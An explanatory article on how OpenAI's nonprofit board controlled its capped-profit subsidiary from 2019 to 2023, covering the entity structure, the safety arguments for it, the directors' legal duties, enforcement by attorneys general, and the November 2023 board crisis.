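# OpenAI's nonprofit board and capped-profit structure as a safety safeguard, 2019–2023

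## How OpenAI came to be a charity that controlled a company

OpenAI is the San Francisco artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT. It began in December 2015 as a charity, and from 2019 the charity controlled a business that took money from outside investors. Under unusual terms that lasted until a reorganisation in October 2025, investors could earn only up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and a nonprofit board, most of whose members held no stake in the business, had final authority. This arrangement reassured many people who feared that advanced AI could do great harm. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within a week. People have argued ever since about how much authority the board really had.

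Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit filed in 2024 by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later fell out with it. The case made emails, contracts and private notes public. On 18 May 2026 the court dismissed his claims because he had filed them too late, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict therefore settled little about whether OpenAI had kept to its charitable purpose.

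### A lab without shareholders

In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, emailed Musk that if humanity was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google owned DeepMind, then the leading AI lab. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which "the tech belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit", while the people working on it would get start-up-like pay if it succeeded. The email appears in Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware from legal scholars, nonprofit leaders and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI's later structure was an attempt to combine the public ownership and private reward that Altman had proposed from the start.

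OpenAI wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition concerns whether machines can do most paid work better than people can, with little supervision, not whether they are conscious or think like humans. People could disagree about how much work counts as "most", and under OpenAI's rules the board would decide when a system qualified as AGI.

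Altman, Musk, the engineer Greg Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever incorporated OpenAI, Inc., which OpenAI later called "OpenAI Nonprofit", in Delaware on 8 December 2015. OpenAI launched publicly three days later, with a promise of $1 billion from its backers and of research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (Higginbotham, 2015, *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*).

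OpenAI Nonprofit was legally a nonstock corporation, meaning it had no shares, so nobody could buy a stake in it, collect dividends or vote out its directors as a shareholder. Its directors still owed a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act for someone else's benefit, or for a stated purpose, rather than for themselves. Directors of an ordinary company owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, while directors of a charity owe it to the charity's purpose.

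Altman described the attraction of a charity to a reporter that December: "It's not like we have a duty to shareholders" (quoted in Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). According to OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk (OpenAI, 2025), he already thought it would probably be better to have an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it. The founders went ahead with the charity alone for the time being.

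### The bill for computing

An early OpenAI mission page put the lab's full-time staff at 60 researchers and engineers. OpenAI had been promised $1 billion, but *Not for Private Gain* puts total donations at $130.5 million. According to the undisputed facts in Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, published by FindLaw, Musk gave about $38 million of that, including $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent.

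The founders changed their minds about money partly because of their work on Dota, a competitive video game. OpenAI's researchers were training a system to play it, and found that a general learning algorithm kept improving as they gave it more computing power, with no obvious ceiling. In August 2017 the system beat one of the world's best players in a one-on-one match. Musk called this the "triggering event" for the next step. If computing power drove progress, a lab that wanted to lead would need to spend billions of dollars a year on it. By 2018 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever put the cost of developing AGI at $10 billion, more than 75 times what donors ever gave. Later models did need much more computing power. GPT-3, released in 2020, took over 17,000 times as much as GPT-1, released two years before.

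This account comes from OpenAI's own court filing, and OpenAI had every reason to make the change look unavoidable. But Musk held the same view at the time, telling the others that they would fail without billions a year, immediately. Neither side questioned that OpenAI had to be at the front. The Charter, the statement of principles that OpenAI published in April 2018, says that safety advocacy and policy work "alone would be insufficient" and that OpenAI must be on the cutting edge. OpenAI could not race Google on donations, though a charity content to study safety or advise governments could have lived on them for a long time.

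How hard the founders tried to raise more as a charity is less clear. Altman said in 2023 that they had "tried and failed enough". According to the court order on FindLaw, Brockman and Sutskever presented ideas for increasing charitable funds to Musk in November 2017. Brockman's private notes from the same month suggest that his mind was already elsewhere. He did not want to tell Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp, as he used the term, is a for-profit company with a declared social aim.)

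OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that the founders, including Musk, had agreed by the middle of 2017 that they needed some kind of for-profit company. They disagreed over who would run it. Musk wanted to be chief executive, hold a majority of the equity and control a majority of the board, at least at first. Sutskever replied that it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator if you chose to". Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports Altman's testimony that the others had asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died, and that Musk had wondered about passing it to his children.

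On 20 September 2017, Musk told the others to either leave and start something themselves or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit. He then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company, and they refused. He resigned from the board on 20 February 2018 but kept paying OpenAI's rent until 2020.

That August, Altman sent him draft terms for a new kind of company, which a charity would control and which would limit how much investors could earn. OpenAI made the plan public on 11 March 2019. In the announcement, OpenAI (2019) wrote that "no pre-existing legal structure we know of strikes the right balance" and called the new structure a "capped-profit" company.

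### The organisation chart, from the top down

The new company, OpenAI LP, was a limited partnership. In this type of business, the general partner runs the company and is liable for its debts. Limited partners contribute money or work and share in the profits, but have little say in running the company. This structure would have appealed to a charity that wanted to raise money from investors without giving them control.

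OpenAI Nonprofit, governed by its board of directors, stood at the top. Before 2019 it had done everything itself. In 2019 it moved "substantially all" of its intellectual property to the partnership, along with its staff. According to the announcement, the partnership employed "most" of the staff, around 100 people, but OpenAI's representative later testified that all the employees had moved. OpenAI wrote in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, that the charity had received fair value in return: a capped stake in the business, priced by an independent valuer, on top of its right to any profits left once investors and employees had reached their caps. The charity kept some educational programmes and policy work. It also kept control of the partnership, which mattered most because the board could now reach the researchers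 and the technology only through the partnership.

The charity controlled the business through the role of general partner. OpenAI's 2019 paperwork used "general partner" as shorthand for the charity itself, but a more detailed chart that OpenAI published later shows a separate company, OpenAI GP, LLC, in that role. *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (Crouse, 2025) explains that the charity wholly owns and controls this company. An LLC, or limited liability company, shields its owners from its debts, which is the usual reason for making one the general partner. OpenAI GP exercised the charity's power over the for-profit subsidiary, so whoever controlled the charity's board also controlled the business.

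**The holding company** was next in the structure, and its role was more about money than control. Named OpenAI Holdings, LLC by 2023, it pooled the financial interests of the charity, the employees and most of the investors, and it owned most of the company below it. Employees held their interests through another entity, Aestas, which the charity's side also managed. *OpenAI corporate structure*, a chart Domdomegg compiled from public records, cites a securities filing that lists OpenAI GP as the executive officer and director of the Aestas management company.

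**The operating company** did the research, sold the products and brought in the large investors. It was OpenAI LP from 2019. From 2023, investors held their interests in OpenAI Global, LLC, and the old partnership continued beneath it as OpenAI OpCo, LLC. OpenAI Global had two members, the LLC equivalent of shareholders: Microsoft, with a minority interest, and OAI Corporation, which the holding company owned. The fullest account of these layers is Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, a digest of the court papers. It is anonymous and should be treated with caution, but OpenAI (2026) named the same two members in a California state filing.

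The board controlled the charity, which controlled OpenAI GP, which in turn controlled the operating company. Investors' money came in mostly through the holding company, though Microsoft invested directly in the operating company. An investor could therefore have a very large claim on the profits without having any formal control.

OpenAI and others use the names of its entities loosely, which causes confusion. In its 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI refers to a "for-profit LLC, which has been under the nonprofit since 2019". Fan and Nguyen draw OpenAI LP as the majority owner of an LLC in which Microsoft holds the rest, which mixes the earlier arrangement with the later one. According to the more exact registration dates in OpenAI's counterclaims, OpenAI LP dates from 19 September 2018, six months before the public heard of it, and became OpenAI OpCo on 23 January 2023.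 OpenAI Global did not exist until 28 December 2022.

Microsoft put its 2019 and 2021 investments into the partnership and its far larger 2023 commitment into OpenAI Global. OpenAI Global's operating agreement, the private contract that governs an LLC, sets out the rights of its members and managers. That agreement is evidence about the structure from 2023 on, and only indirectly about the promises OpenAI made in 2019.

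### Timeline, April 2018 to November 2023

The dates below follow the court order, OpenAI's counterclaims, and Fan and Nguyen's history.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2018 | OpenAI publishes its Charter. |
| 31 August 2018 | Altman sends Musk draft terms for OpenAI LP. |
| 19 September 2018 | OpenAI registers the partnership in Delaware. |
| 11 March 2019 | OpenAI announces OpenAI LP and the capped-profit structure. |
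| July 2019 | Microsoft agrees to invest $1 billion in OpenAI LP. |
| June 2020 | OpenAI launches GPT-3. |
| March 2021 | Microsoft invests a further $2 billion. |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT. |
| 28 December 2022 | OpenAI forms OpenAI Global, LLC. |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion in OpenAI Global; OpenAI LP becomes OpenAI OpCo, LLC. |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4. |
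| May 2023 | Altman describes the structure to Congress. |
| 17 November 2023 | The board removes Altman as chief executive. |
| 22 November 2023 | Altman returns as chief executive, with a new board. |

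## Why people worried about AI risk trusted the structure

In March 2017, two years before OpenAI announced that it would take investors, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy was a San Francisco grant-maker that funded AI safety research and regarded advanced AI as a possible cause of global catastrophe. It also secured a seat on OpenAI's board for its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other director.

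Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit of its grant to OpenAI to come from the partnership, not the money. It wanted to get close to any lab outside universities and government that was openly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the field and employed top researchers. Only OpenAI and Google's DeepMind clearly seemed to fit that description. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It was willing to spend a lot for a fairly small chance of a very large effect.

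Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week for staff meetings and other discussions. He would try to persuade people there to research alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and to study closely the policy problems that AI might bring. Open Philanthropy did not mention in its explanation the board's power to halt a project or dismiss the chief executive, which was central to later arguments for trusting OpenAI.

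Open Philanthropy said it would review the grant informally each year and more thoroughly after three years. It would ask whether the partnership had changed anything OpenAI did, whether OpenAI was still a leading lab, and how far the two organisations agreed about risk. They had disagreed when OpenAI launched, because OpenAI stressed spreading AI widely while Open Philanthropy thought labs might need to keep some breakthroughs secure to prevent misuse or accidents. By 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement, but it would not have been surprised if new ones arose.

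OpenAI and Open Philanthropy had close personal ties. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties at the end of its announcement. Earlier in the announcement, it said it had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on the views of its technical advisers. So Karnofsky, who was to watch over OpenAI's safety work, had presumably formed some of his opinion of OpenAI from people who worked there. That opinion may still have been right, and the friendships probably gave him better access than a stranger would have had.

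Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and his later explanation of the seat's purpose matches the original one. In January 2023 he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that much of the point had been to take part in OpenAI's early decisions and help govern it for a few years. He agreed that faster progress in AI left less time to prepare for it, but he thought OpenAI was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place.

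### What Open Philanthropy gave for the seat

Some people thought Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was a bargain for a seat on OpenAI's board, since it was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had promised. The blogger Benjamin Hoffman (2017) disagreed in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. He reasoned that if the money hardly mattered to OpenAI, it must be getting something else for the seat, and the obvious candidate was Open Philanthropy's public support. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

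Readers objected in the comments. One asked for evidence that OpenAI needed anyone's approval, when it had famous founders and all the talent it wanted. Another could not think of anyone who had taken the grant as proof that OpenAI was serious about safety. Hoffman replied that he worried that people would see a year later that Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI as part of its AI safety work, and take this as an endorsement. Someone else pointed out that OpenAI's $1 billion was only a pledge, so $30 million in cash might matter a good deal. Hoffman thought this would be worse, because the grant would then be expanding an organisation he believed was making AI more dangerous.

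The comment about pledges turned out to be right. Donors gave OpenAI much less than they had promised, so Open Philanthropy's grant, if OpenAI received all of it, made up nearly a quarter of the total, and Hoffman's inference from the low price doesn't hold.

His worry about endorsement did not depend on the price, and people were still having the same argument years later. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, listed jobs at OpenAI. In the discussion of *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board*, the advisers said that a listing was not an endorsement, and a critic answered that it looked like one. The advisers defended the listings on the value of the particular jobs and did not appeal to OpenAI's governance.

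### The reaction to the capped-profit company

Doubts spread beyond the AI safety world on 11 March 2019, when OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary. Investors in the first round could earn up to 100 times what they put in. TechCrunch pointed out that someone who invested $10 million would reach the limit only after making $1 billion, so people understandably thought the company was "limited" in name only. It suggested that a cap of 10 or 20 times might have been enough, and asked how OpenAI now differed from the giant companies it had set itself against.

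OpenAI said that the cap on returns was so high because the risk was high, and that later investors should expect less. If it succeeded, it expected to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe to investors and staff. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, repeated the argument about the cost of computing power on Reddit. Jack Clark, its policy director, told TechCrunch that the same people would keep leading the work and that everyone involved had been discussing the plan for more than a year. These replies explained why OpenAI wanted the money and why its staff were not alarmed, but not what would keep the terms from getting looser.

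Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher outside OpenAI, raised that question in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, which he wrote the next day but published only in 2020. He asked what would prevent OpenAI from moving further away from being a pure nonprofit, since it had done so once. He also asked whether the cap on returns could rise from 100 times to 1,000 times, and whether directors with a financial stake might use their wealth to take over the board's decisions. OpenAI had already partly answered him in a sentence that few people seem to have dwelt on. It said it was legally and personally committed to the mission, but about the structure it said only that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

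Irpan was still mildly in favour. If AGI came soon, OpenAI would need the money, and he thought it was good to have a company with an AGI safety team working on it. Otherwise, some venture capitalists would lose money on a risk they had understood. He noticed that people's reactions depended on what they believed about AGI. Those who thought it might come soon mostly saw investors as a necessary evil, because a lab without money would have no influence on what happened. Many of the critics suspected that OpenAI did not believe its own claims about AGI and was making them to stay solvent. If Irpan was right, the people most frightened of AI were among the most willing to accept the new company.

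Some people worried about AI risk did not know the structure's terms well. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post on a forum popular with them, reports that its writer and the writer's friends had misunderstood the cap. The limit of 100 times the investment applied to the first round, and OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor.

### What directors and staff believed

Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, joined the board in November 2018, when the plan for a for-profit subsidiary was under way. In a recorded deposition that the jury saw at the 2026 trial, she said she had been "cautiously optimistic" and had believed that OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors", The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. She had resigned in November 2023 after Altman's return, so she may have remembered more caution than she felt when she joined.

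Irpan saw current and former OpenAI employees voicing cautious support for the new company in 2019, though he noted that people with complaints might have kept quiet. Three years later Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI, defended his employer in more detail in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, which listed five mistaken beliefs he had come across, including that OpenAI was a purely for-profit organisation. Adam Scholl, a reader, replied that almost nobody held three of the five, and that Hilton was rebutting cruder claims than the critics made. He thought the post had an effect much like "safetywashing", a term for making a company look safer than it is. A critic could know about the nonprofit and still doubt that it would make much difference.

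Other employees described their trust in the structure only after they had begun to lose it. In April 2025 twelve former employees, including Hilton, asked to file a brief in support of Musk's lawsuit. Most had worked on safety or policy. They wrote that the nonprofit framework was a key reason they and many others had joined, according to Neowin's *Former OpenAI employees back Elon Musk's lawsuit over company restructure*. They also said that OpenAI had used the structure in recruiting, and recalled a staff meeting in late 2020 at which Altman stressed the nonprofit's oversight, as reported in Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025). Jan Leike, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, wrote that the company's plans to reorganise were "not what I signed up for when I joined OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI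 employees say Sam Altman misled them*.

All of these people were trying to stop OpenAI from weakening the nonprofit, which gave them a reason to stress how much it had once meant to them. The judge refused to accept the brief because it made factual assertions and did not help her with the legal questions, according to *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI*. Rosie Campbell, one of the twelve, testified at the trial that OpenAI's mission had attracted her. Her claim is weaker than the brief's, because people can admire a mission without asking who can enforce it.

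Todor Markov, who also signed, had decided that the trust was a mistake. He called OpenAI's Charter "a smoke screen" that attracted and kept idealistic staff "while providing no real check on OpenAI's growth" (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). By then Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor, but he held a large part of his savings in OpenAI equity and stood to lose money if Musk won, so self-interest does not easily explain his view. Although he and the colleagues who still valued the nonprofit disagreed about whether it had ever restrained OpenAI, they agreed that its promises had helped the company hire people like them.

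### Altman's list for the Senate

In 2017 Altman said that OpenAI wanted to be accountable only to humanity as a whole. In 2020 he said that if AGI could capture most of the world's future wealth, it would not be acceptable for one group of investors to own it. *Not for Private Gain* quotes both remarks.

He gave the fullest version on 16 May 2023 to a subcommittee of the US Senate's Judiciary Committee. OpenAI's unusual structure "ensures that it remains focused on this long-term mission", wrote Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*. He listed five provisions:

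1. The principal entity was OpenAI Nonprofit, a public charity.
2. OpenAI Nonprofit fully controlled the subsidiary that held the for-profit operations, which were subject to profit caps.
3. Every director had a fiduciary duty to advance the mission of safe and broadly beneficial AGI. The subsidiary could make and distribute profits, but the mission came first, and the main beneficiary was humanity.
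4. Most of the board was independent, and independent directors held no equity in OpenAI.
5. Binding legal commitments capped the profits of investors and employees, and OpenAI Nonprofit kept everything left over.

Altman added that Microsoft had no board seat and did not control OpenAI, and that OpenAI had reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern.

The list covers who had authority over OpenAI and what might tempt them to misuse it, but not what the directors would find out about the technology or what would happen if they gave an order that the company disliked. When Altman discussed safety elsewhere in the testimony, he said that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 with help from outside experts, and did not mention the directors having any part in that work.

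Karnofsky had made a more general case for such structures a few months earlier in *What AI companies can do today to help*, a post on his blog, Cold Takes. He wrote that someone could sue a standard corporation for holding back a profitable AI system that risked a global catastrophe. Shareholders can also replace the directors, who can replace the chief executive. A company could avoid both problems with a different structure, and he gave the example of a for-profit controlled by a nonprofit, linking to OpenAI.

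Karnofsky made probably the best argument for the structure, and it was fairly modest. He wanted the people with the final say to care about humanity and to be legally free to act on that concern. But a board that is free to stop a dangerous project may still fail to do so, and he thought companies also had to invest in executives and directors who could make hard decisions well.

### Five conditions for the structure to work

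Suppose that OpenAI was about to build or release something dangerous. For the board to protect the public, five things had to be true:

1. The board had the legal power to stop the company.
2. Its members had no conflicting interests that would hold them back.
3. They learned of the danger in time.
4. The company obeyed their order.
5. Rivals did not cancel the gain by going ahead with something just as dangerous.

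The protection fails if any one of these five conditions fails. If each had an independent 80% chance of holding, all five would hold only about a third of the time. In practice they were not independent. For example, outside directors with no stake in a company have fewer conflicts of interest than its employees, but are less likely to hear about a problem early.

Supporters openly cited the board's legal power and its freedom from conflicts of interest. Almost everything on Altman's list falls under one of these. OpenAI had also promised in 2019 that only directors without a financial stake would vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Even TechCrunch, which disliked the cap, accepted that in theory this left control with people who had nothing to gain by abusing it. However, the promise covered only directors' own financial stakes, and Karnofsky had other ties to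 the company. He had friends working at OpenAI when he joined the board, and by 2023 he was disclosing that his wife, a former employee, owned equity in it.

Supporters said much less about how the board would learn of a danger. Karnofsky's weekly visits helped with this in 2017, but they depended on one director having the time and the friendships to make them. McCauley testified that the structure depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed. In his 2023 post, Karnofsky urged AI companies to decide in advance when they would stop training more powerful models and whom they would notify if they thought a model was dangerous. He did not say that OpenAI or anyone else had settled these questions.

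OpenAI's assurance that investors and employees would obey the board rested on written agreements. All of them signed that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if it cost them some or all of their stake. A large purple box at the top of the documents drew attention to this. Signing made it harder to sue or claim surprise, but it didn't oblige researchers to stay or investors to put in more money after a decision they hated. OpenAI had also created the for-profit subsidiary partly to offer staff "startup-like equity", which gave them a personal reason to object if the board ever put safety ahead of growth.

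Karnofsky anticipated this problem in early 2023, when he wrote that he would not want to run a company that had to give up a very profitable system, with "lots of angry employees and investors" asking what their shares were worth. He suggested choosing staff and investors carefully and warning them early about the decisions that might come. Other people drew the lesson only after the board had removed Altman and he had returned. *The OpenAI governance transition*, a later forum post, described the board's control as having always been "inherently conditional on the support of the employees and stakeholders". Altman had testified, without any such qualification, that the subsidiary was "fully controlled" by the nonprofit.

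OpenAI did address rivals, but mainly those that shared its values. In its Charter, it promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to AGI and to help it instead. In its 2019 announcement, it said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing. Neither promise covered a careless competitor that continued after OpenAI's board had ordered OpenAI to stop.

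In a January 2023 conversation with Patel, Karnofsky contrasted a "competition frame", in which people try to make sure that someone they trust builds powerful AI first, with a "caution frame", in which everyone works together to avoid building something that gets out of control. He thought both mattered, but was less keen than most newcomers on picking a favourite and helping it race ahead. He also expected several developers to be close behind one another. In that case, a halt at OpenAI would gain little time unless the others halted too. OpenAI's directors would also find it hard to order a halt, because OpenAI's strategy depended on staying at the cutting edge, and stopping would give up the influence that was supposed to justify building AGI.

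## The board's legal control and its duty to humanity

On paper, OpenAI's board had more power over its company than most boards do. Shareholders in an ordinary company can vote out the directors and sue them for giving away the company's money. At OpenAI, only the directors could vote out a director, and investors in the for-profit subsidiary had accepted in writing that the mission came before their returns.

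### Where the board's power came from

The certificate of incorporation that the founders filed in Delaware determined who could choose OpenAI Nonprofit's directors. A nonstock corporation has members instead of shareholders, and in a professional association, thousands of members may elect the board. According to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), a critical study by two Harvard legal scholars, OpenAI Nonprofit's directors were its only members, so they alone could elect or remove a director. Many charities choose their directors this way.

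The rule kept investors, staff and donors from taking over the board by vote. It also meant that outsiders could not vote out a bad board, and it allowed a majority of the directors to expel the rest. The board used that power in November 2023, when it removed Altman as a director as well as chief executive.

OpenAI Nonprofit owned OpenAI GP, the company that managed the for-profit subsidiary, so the nonprofit's board could overrule or replace the subsidiary's executives without asking the investors. Fried and Reiter think the law probably gave OpenAI little choice about this, because a charity that ran its business through a company with private investors likely had to keep its own directors, or people they appointed, in charge. OpenAI presented the nonprofit's control as a safeguard it had designed, but some version of that control may have been required because OpenAI started as a charity.

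The managers of a Delaware LLC normally owe duties to the company and its investors, so ownership alone would not have freed the board to ignore investors. Delaware law allows an LLC's operating agreement to reduce or remove those duties. OpenAI did not have to file its agreement publicly, and outsiders know only parts of it. From those parts, Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors "appear to have had no obligation other than to carry out" the nonprofit's mission.

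The best-known part warned every investor in OpenAI Global that they could lose all their money. It advised them to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it might be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". It also stated that the company's duty to the mission and to the Charter's principles took "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Fried and Reiter copied this text from a newsletter by Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry. They date OpenAI Global to 2019, but OpenAI formed it in December 2022, so the warning is better evidence of what later investors accepted than of what the first investors accepted.

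The warning made it very hard for an investor to claim that OpenAI had promised a profit. If the board had halted a lucrative project because it was dangerous, investors would have had little ground for complaint. But their contracts still entitled them to a share of any profits up to their caps, and OpenAI could not have used the word "donation" in the warning to justify withholding what it owed.

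The board's control was also less permanent than it looked. In February 2022, Altman sent Microsoft plans for restructuring OpenAI, according to the court order on FindLaw. One aim was to "[r]emove [the] Nonprofit from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk". Private benefit is the tax-law term for a charity's resources serving private people instead of the public, which is a concern for a charity that runs a business for outside investors. OpenAI did not carry out the plan at the time. Fifteen months later, Altman told the Senate that the nonprofit fully controlled the subsidiary. He described the existing structure accurately but did not mention that he had considered ending that control.

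### What the directors owed, and to whom

The common claim that OpenAI's board had a legal duty to humanity conflates a sentence in the Charter, the purpose in the certificate of incorporation, and the duties that Delaware law places on the directors of any charity. These differ considerably in how a court could enforce them.

OpenAI wrote in its Charter, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Courts can normally enforce a fiduciary duty, but nobody can sue on humanity's behalf for a breach of the Charter. The agreements that investors and employees signed gave the Charter some legal weight by protecting OpenAI from investors who might object when it put the Charter first. However, these agreements gave the public no claim against OpenAI for prioritizing profit.

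The purpose in the certificate binds the charity, but its wording has changed. In 2015, OpenAI's specific purpose was to "provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial ...". The technology was to benefit the public, and OpenAI was not to serve anyone's private gain. By 2025, the purpose was "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", as Not for Private Gain quotes it, and the ban on private gain remained. The directors were the charity's only members, so no outside member had a vote on the change.

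The older purpose describes an activity, so a charity that stopped funding or doing AI research would have had trouble claiming to pursue it. Because the newer purpose describes a result, OpenAI could pursue it by building AGI, helping someone else build it, or, in principle, refusing to build something dangerous. The open letter quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

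The investors' warning stated the mission slightly differently from the certificate, as "ensuring that safe artificial general intelligence is developed and benefits all of humanity". That version requires somebody to develop AGI, so a board that came to believe safe AGI was decades away could more easily justify ending OpenAI's research under the certificate. If the two conflict, the certificate determines the charity's purpose.

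Delaware law also imposes personal duties of loyalty and care on the directors, who must put the charity's interests ahead of their own and inform themselves properly before making decisions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with OpenAI about its reorganisation, describes the directors as owing these duties to the charity, its mission and its "public beneficiaries". This is the closest legal equivalent to the Charter's duty to humanity.

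The directors' legal duty was much narrower than a duty to do what is best for everyone. A court would mainly ask whether they had conflicts of interest, had looked into the matter, and honestly meant to further the charity's purpose. It would not usually ask whether they had chosen the best policy. The law was therefore much better suited to catching a director who sold OpenAI's technology cheaply to a friend than to settling whether OpenAI was releasing its models too quickly, which was what people worried about AI risk most wanted the board to judge.

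### Who could take the directors to court

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had the clearest right to enforce these duties. OpenAI Nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware, and it operated and held its assets in California, where the attorney general supervises out-of-state charities that do business there. Both attorneys general could act for members of the public, who could not sue on their own.

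Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust (property held for a charitable purpose) in California. That year, the state's supreme court allowed people with a "special interest" in a charity, such as its trustees, to sue as well, partly because leaving all enforcement to one official was difficult in practice. A California court later let a donor sue over a gift to endow a professorship at the University of California, Los Angeles, after the university failed to hire a qualified person for it. Judge Gonzalez Rogers reviewed this history in her January 2026 order (on FindLaw) and held that Musk could sue as a donor.

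OpenAI (2025) had asked the judge to rule that Musk lacked standing, the legal right to bring the claim, and that there was no charitable trust for him to enforce. It argued in part that he had donated indirectly, through funds that legally owned the money once he had paid it in. If OpenAI had won on standing, Musk could not have sued to enforce its promises, although he gave more than a quarter of all the money it raised as a charity. In 2023, a dissenting director might have been able to sue in California, and perhaps a large donor could have too. An AI researcher who thought OpenAI was endangering the world could only have written to an attorney general, who might not have replied.

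Neither attorney general appears to have intervened publicly at OpenAI before November 2023, although private enquiries may have gone unreported. By then the charity had been running its work through a business with outside investors for more than four years. Both offices were involved in Musk's lawsuit by March 2025, but neither had brought its own case. Delaware's attorney general had filed a brief. California's attorney general, whom Musk had tried to bring into the case, had asked the court to be dismissed from it and took no position on whether OpenAI had done wrong. These details come from *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a close reading of the court papers by a pseudonymous blogger who is not a lawyer.

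For years, OpenAI's directors had legal duties to the public, but no one publicly checked how they carried them out. This gave the board a great deal of freedom, whether it was conscientious, careless or compliant.

### Could the directors let the company collapse?

During the November 2023 crisis, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accused the directors of violating their fiduciary duties, saying it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One director replied, "The destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission." Fried and Reiter take the exchange from a December 2023 New York Times report.

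The directors owed their duties to the charity, not to the for-profit subsidiary it controlled, so the director's reply is less outrageous than it may sound. The purpose in the certificate does not include OpenAI's survival. OpenAI had written in the Charter that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to reach the same result, and investors knew that they might lose everything they had invested. Fried and Reiter also conclude that the directors had no fiduciary duty to avoid harming investors.

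A stronger argument for Kwon than the investors' losses was that charity directors must protect the charity's assets as well as its purpose. Under the Delaware rule that Not for Private Gain quotes, an action is beyond a charity's legal powers if it poses "a palpable and identifiable threat" to the charity's goals or "jeopardizes its assets". Directors with no conflict of interest cannot make such an action valid by approving it. By 2023 OpenAI Nonprofit had few assets that did not depend on the subsidiary, so if the subsidiary collapsed, the charity would lose most of its wealth and its influence over AI.

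The signatories of the open letter used this rule in 2025 to oppose a plan to remove the nonprofit's control. They argued that no amount of money would serve the nonprofit's purpose as well as control over one of the world's leading AI companies. The same reasoning is also a case against letting the company collapse, since control over an empty company is worth very little.

At most charities, protecting the assets also serves the purpose, as when a museum protects its paintings. OpenAI was unusual because its most valuable asset could also be the greatest threat to its purpose. Suppose the directors had learned that a new model would probably help terrorists make biological weapons, and that OpenAI could not keep it from being stolen. Destroying the model might have ruined the subsidiary, but it would have been hard to call that a betrayal of the charity. A rule against ever sacrificing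 an asset would have required the directors to preserve the dangerous model.

By November 2023 the board had lost confidence in the chief executive, Sam Altman, and about 700 of the 770 employees were threatening to follow him to Microsoft. If they had gone, many of them would have carried on similar work at an ordinary company, whose directors had no duty to put humanity first. To defend letting OpenAI collapse, its directors would have needed some reason to think that this was better for the world than keeping Altman, such as that the disruption would slow development or that Microsoft would be more careful. The directors told employees that removing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission", but this judgement about Altman did not include a comparison of what would happen with and without OpenAI.

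Kwon was wrong as a general rule, because the charity's directors could sometimes let the company fail. His case was much stronger on the facts of that week, when the charity stood to lose its assets without any obvious gain to its purpose. No court had to decide the question, but one would probably still have hesitated to overrule directors who were honest, informed and free of conflicts. How well informed they were would have mattered a lot.

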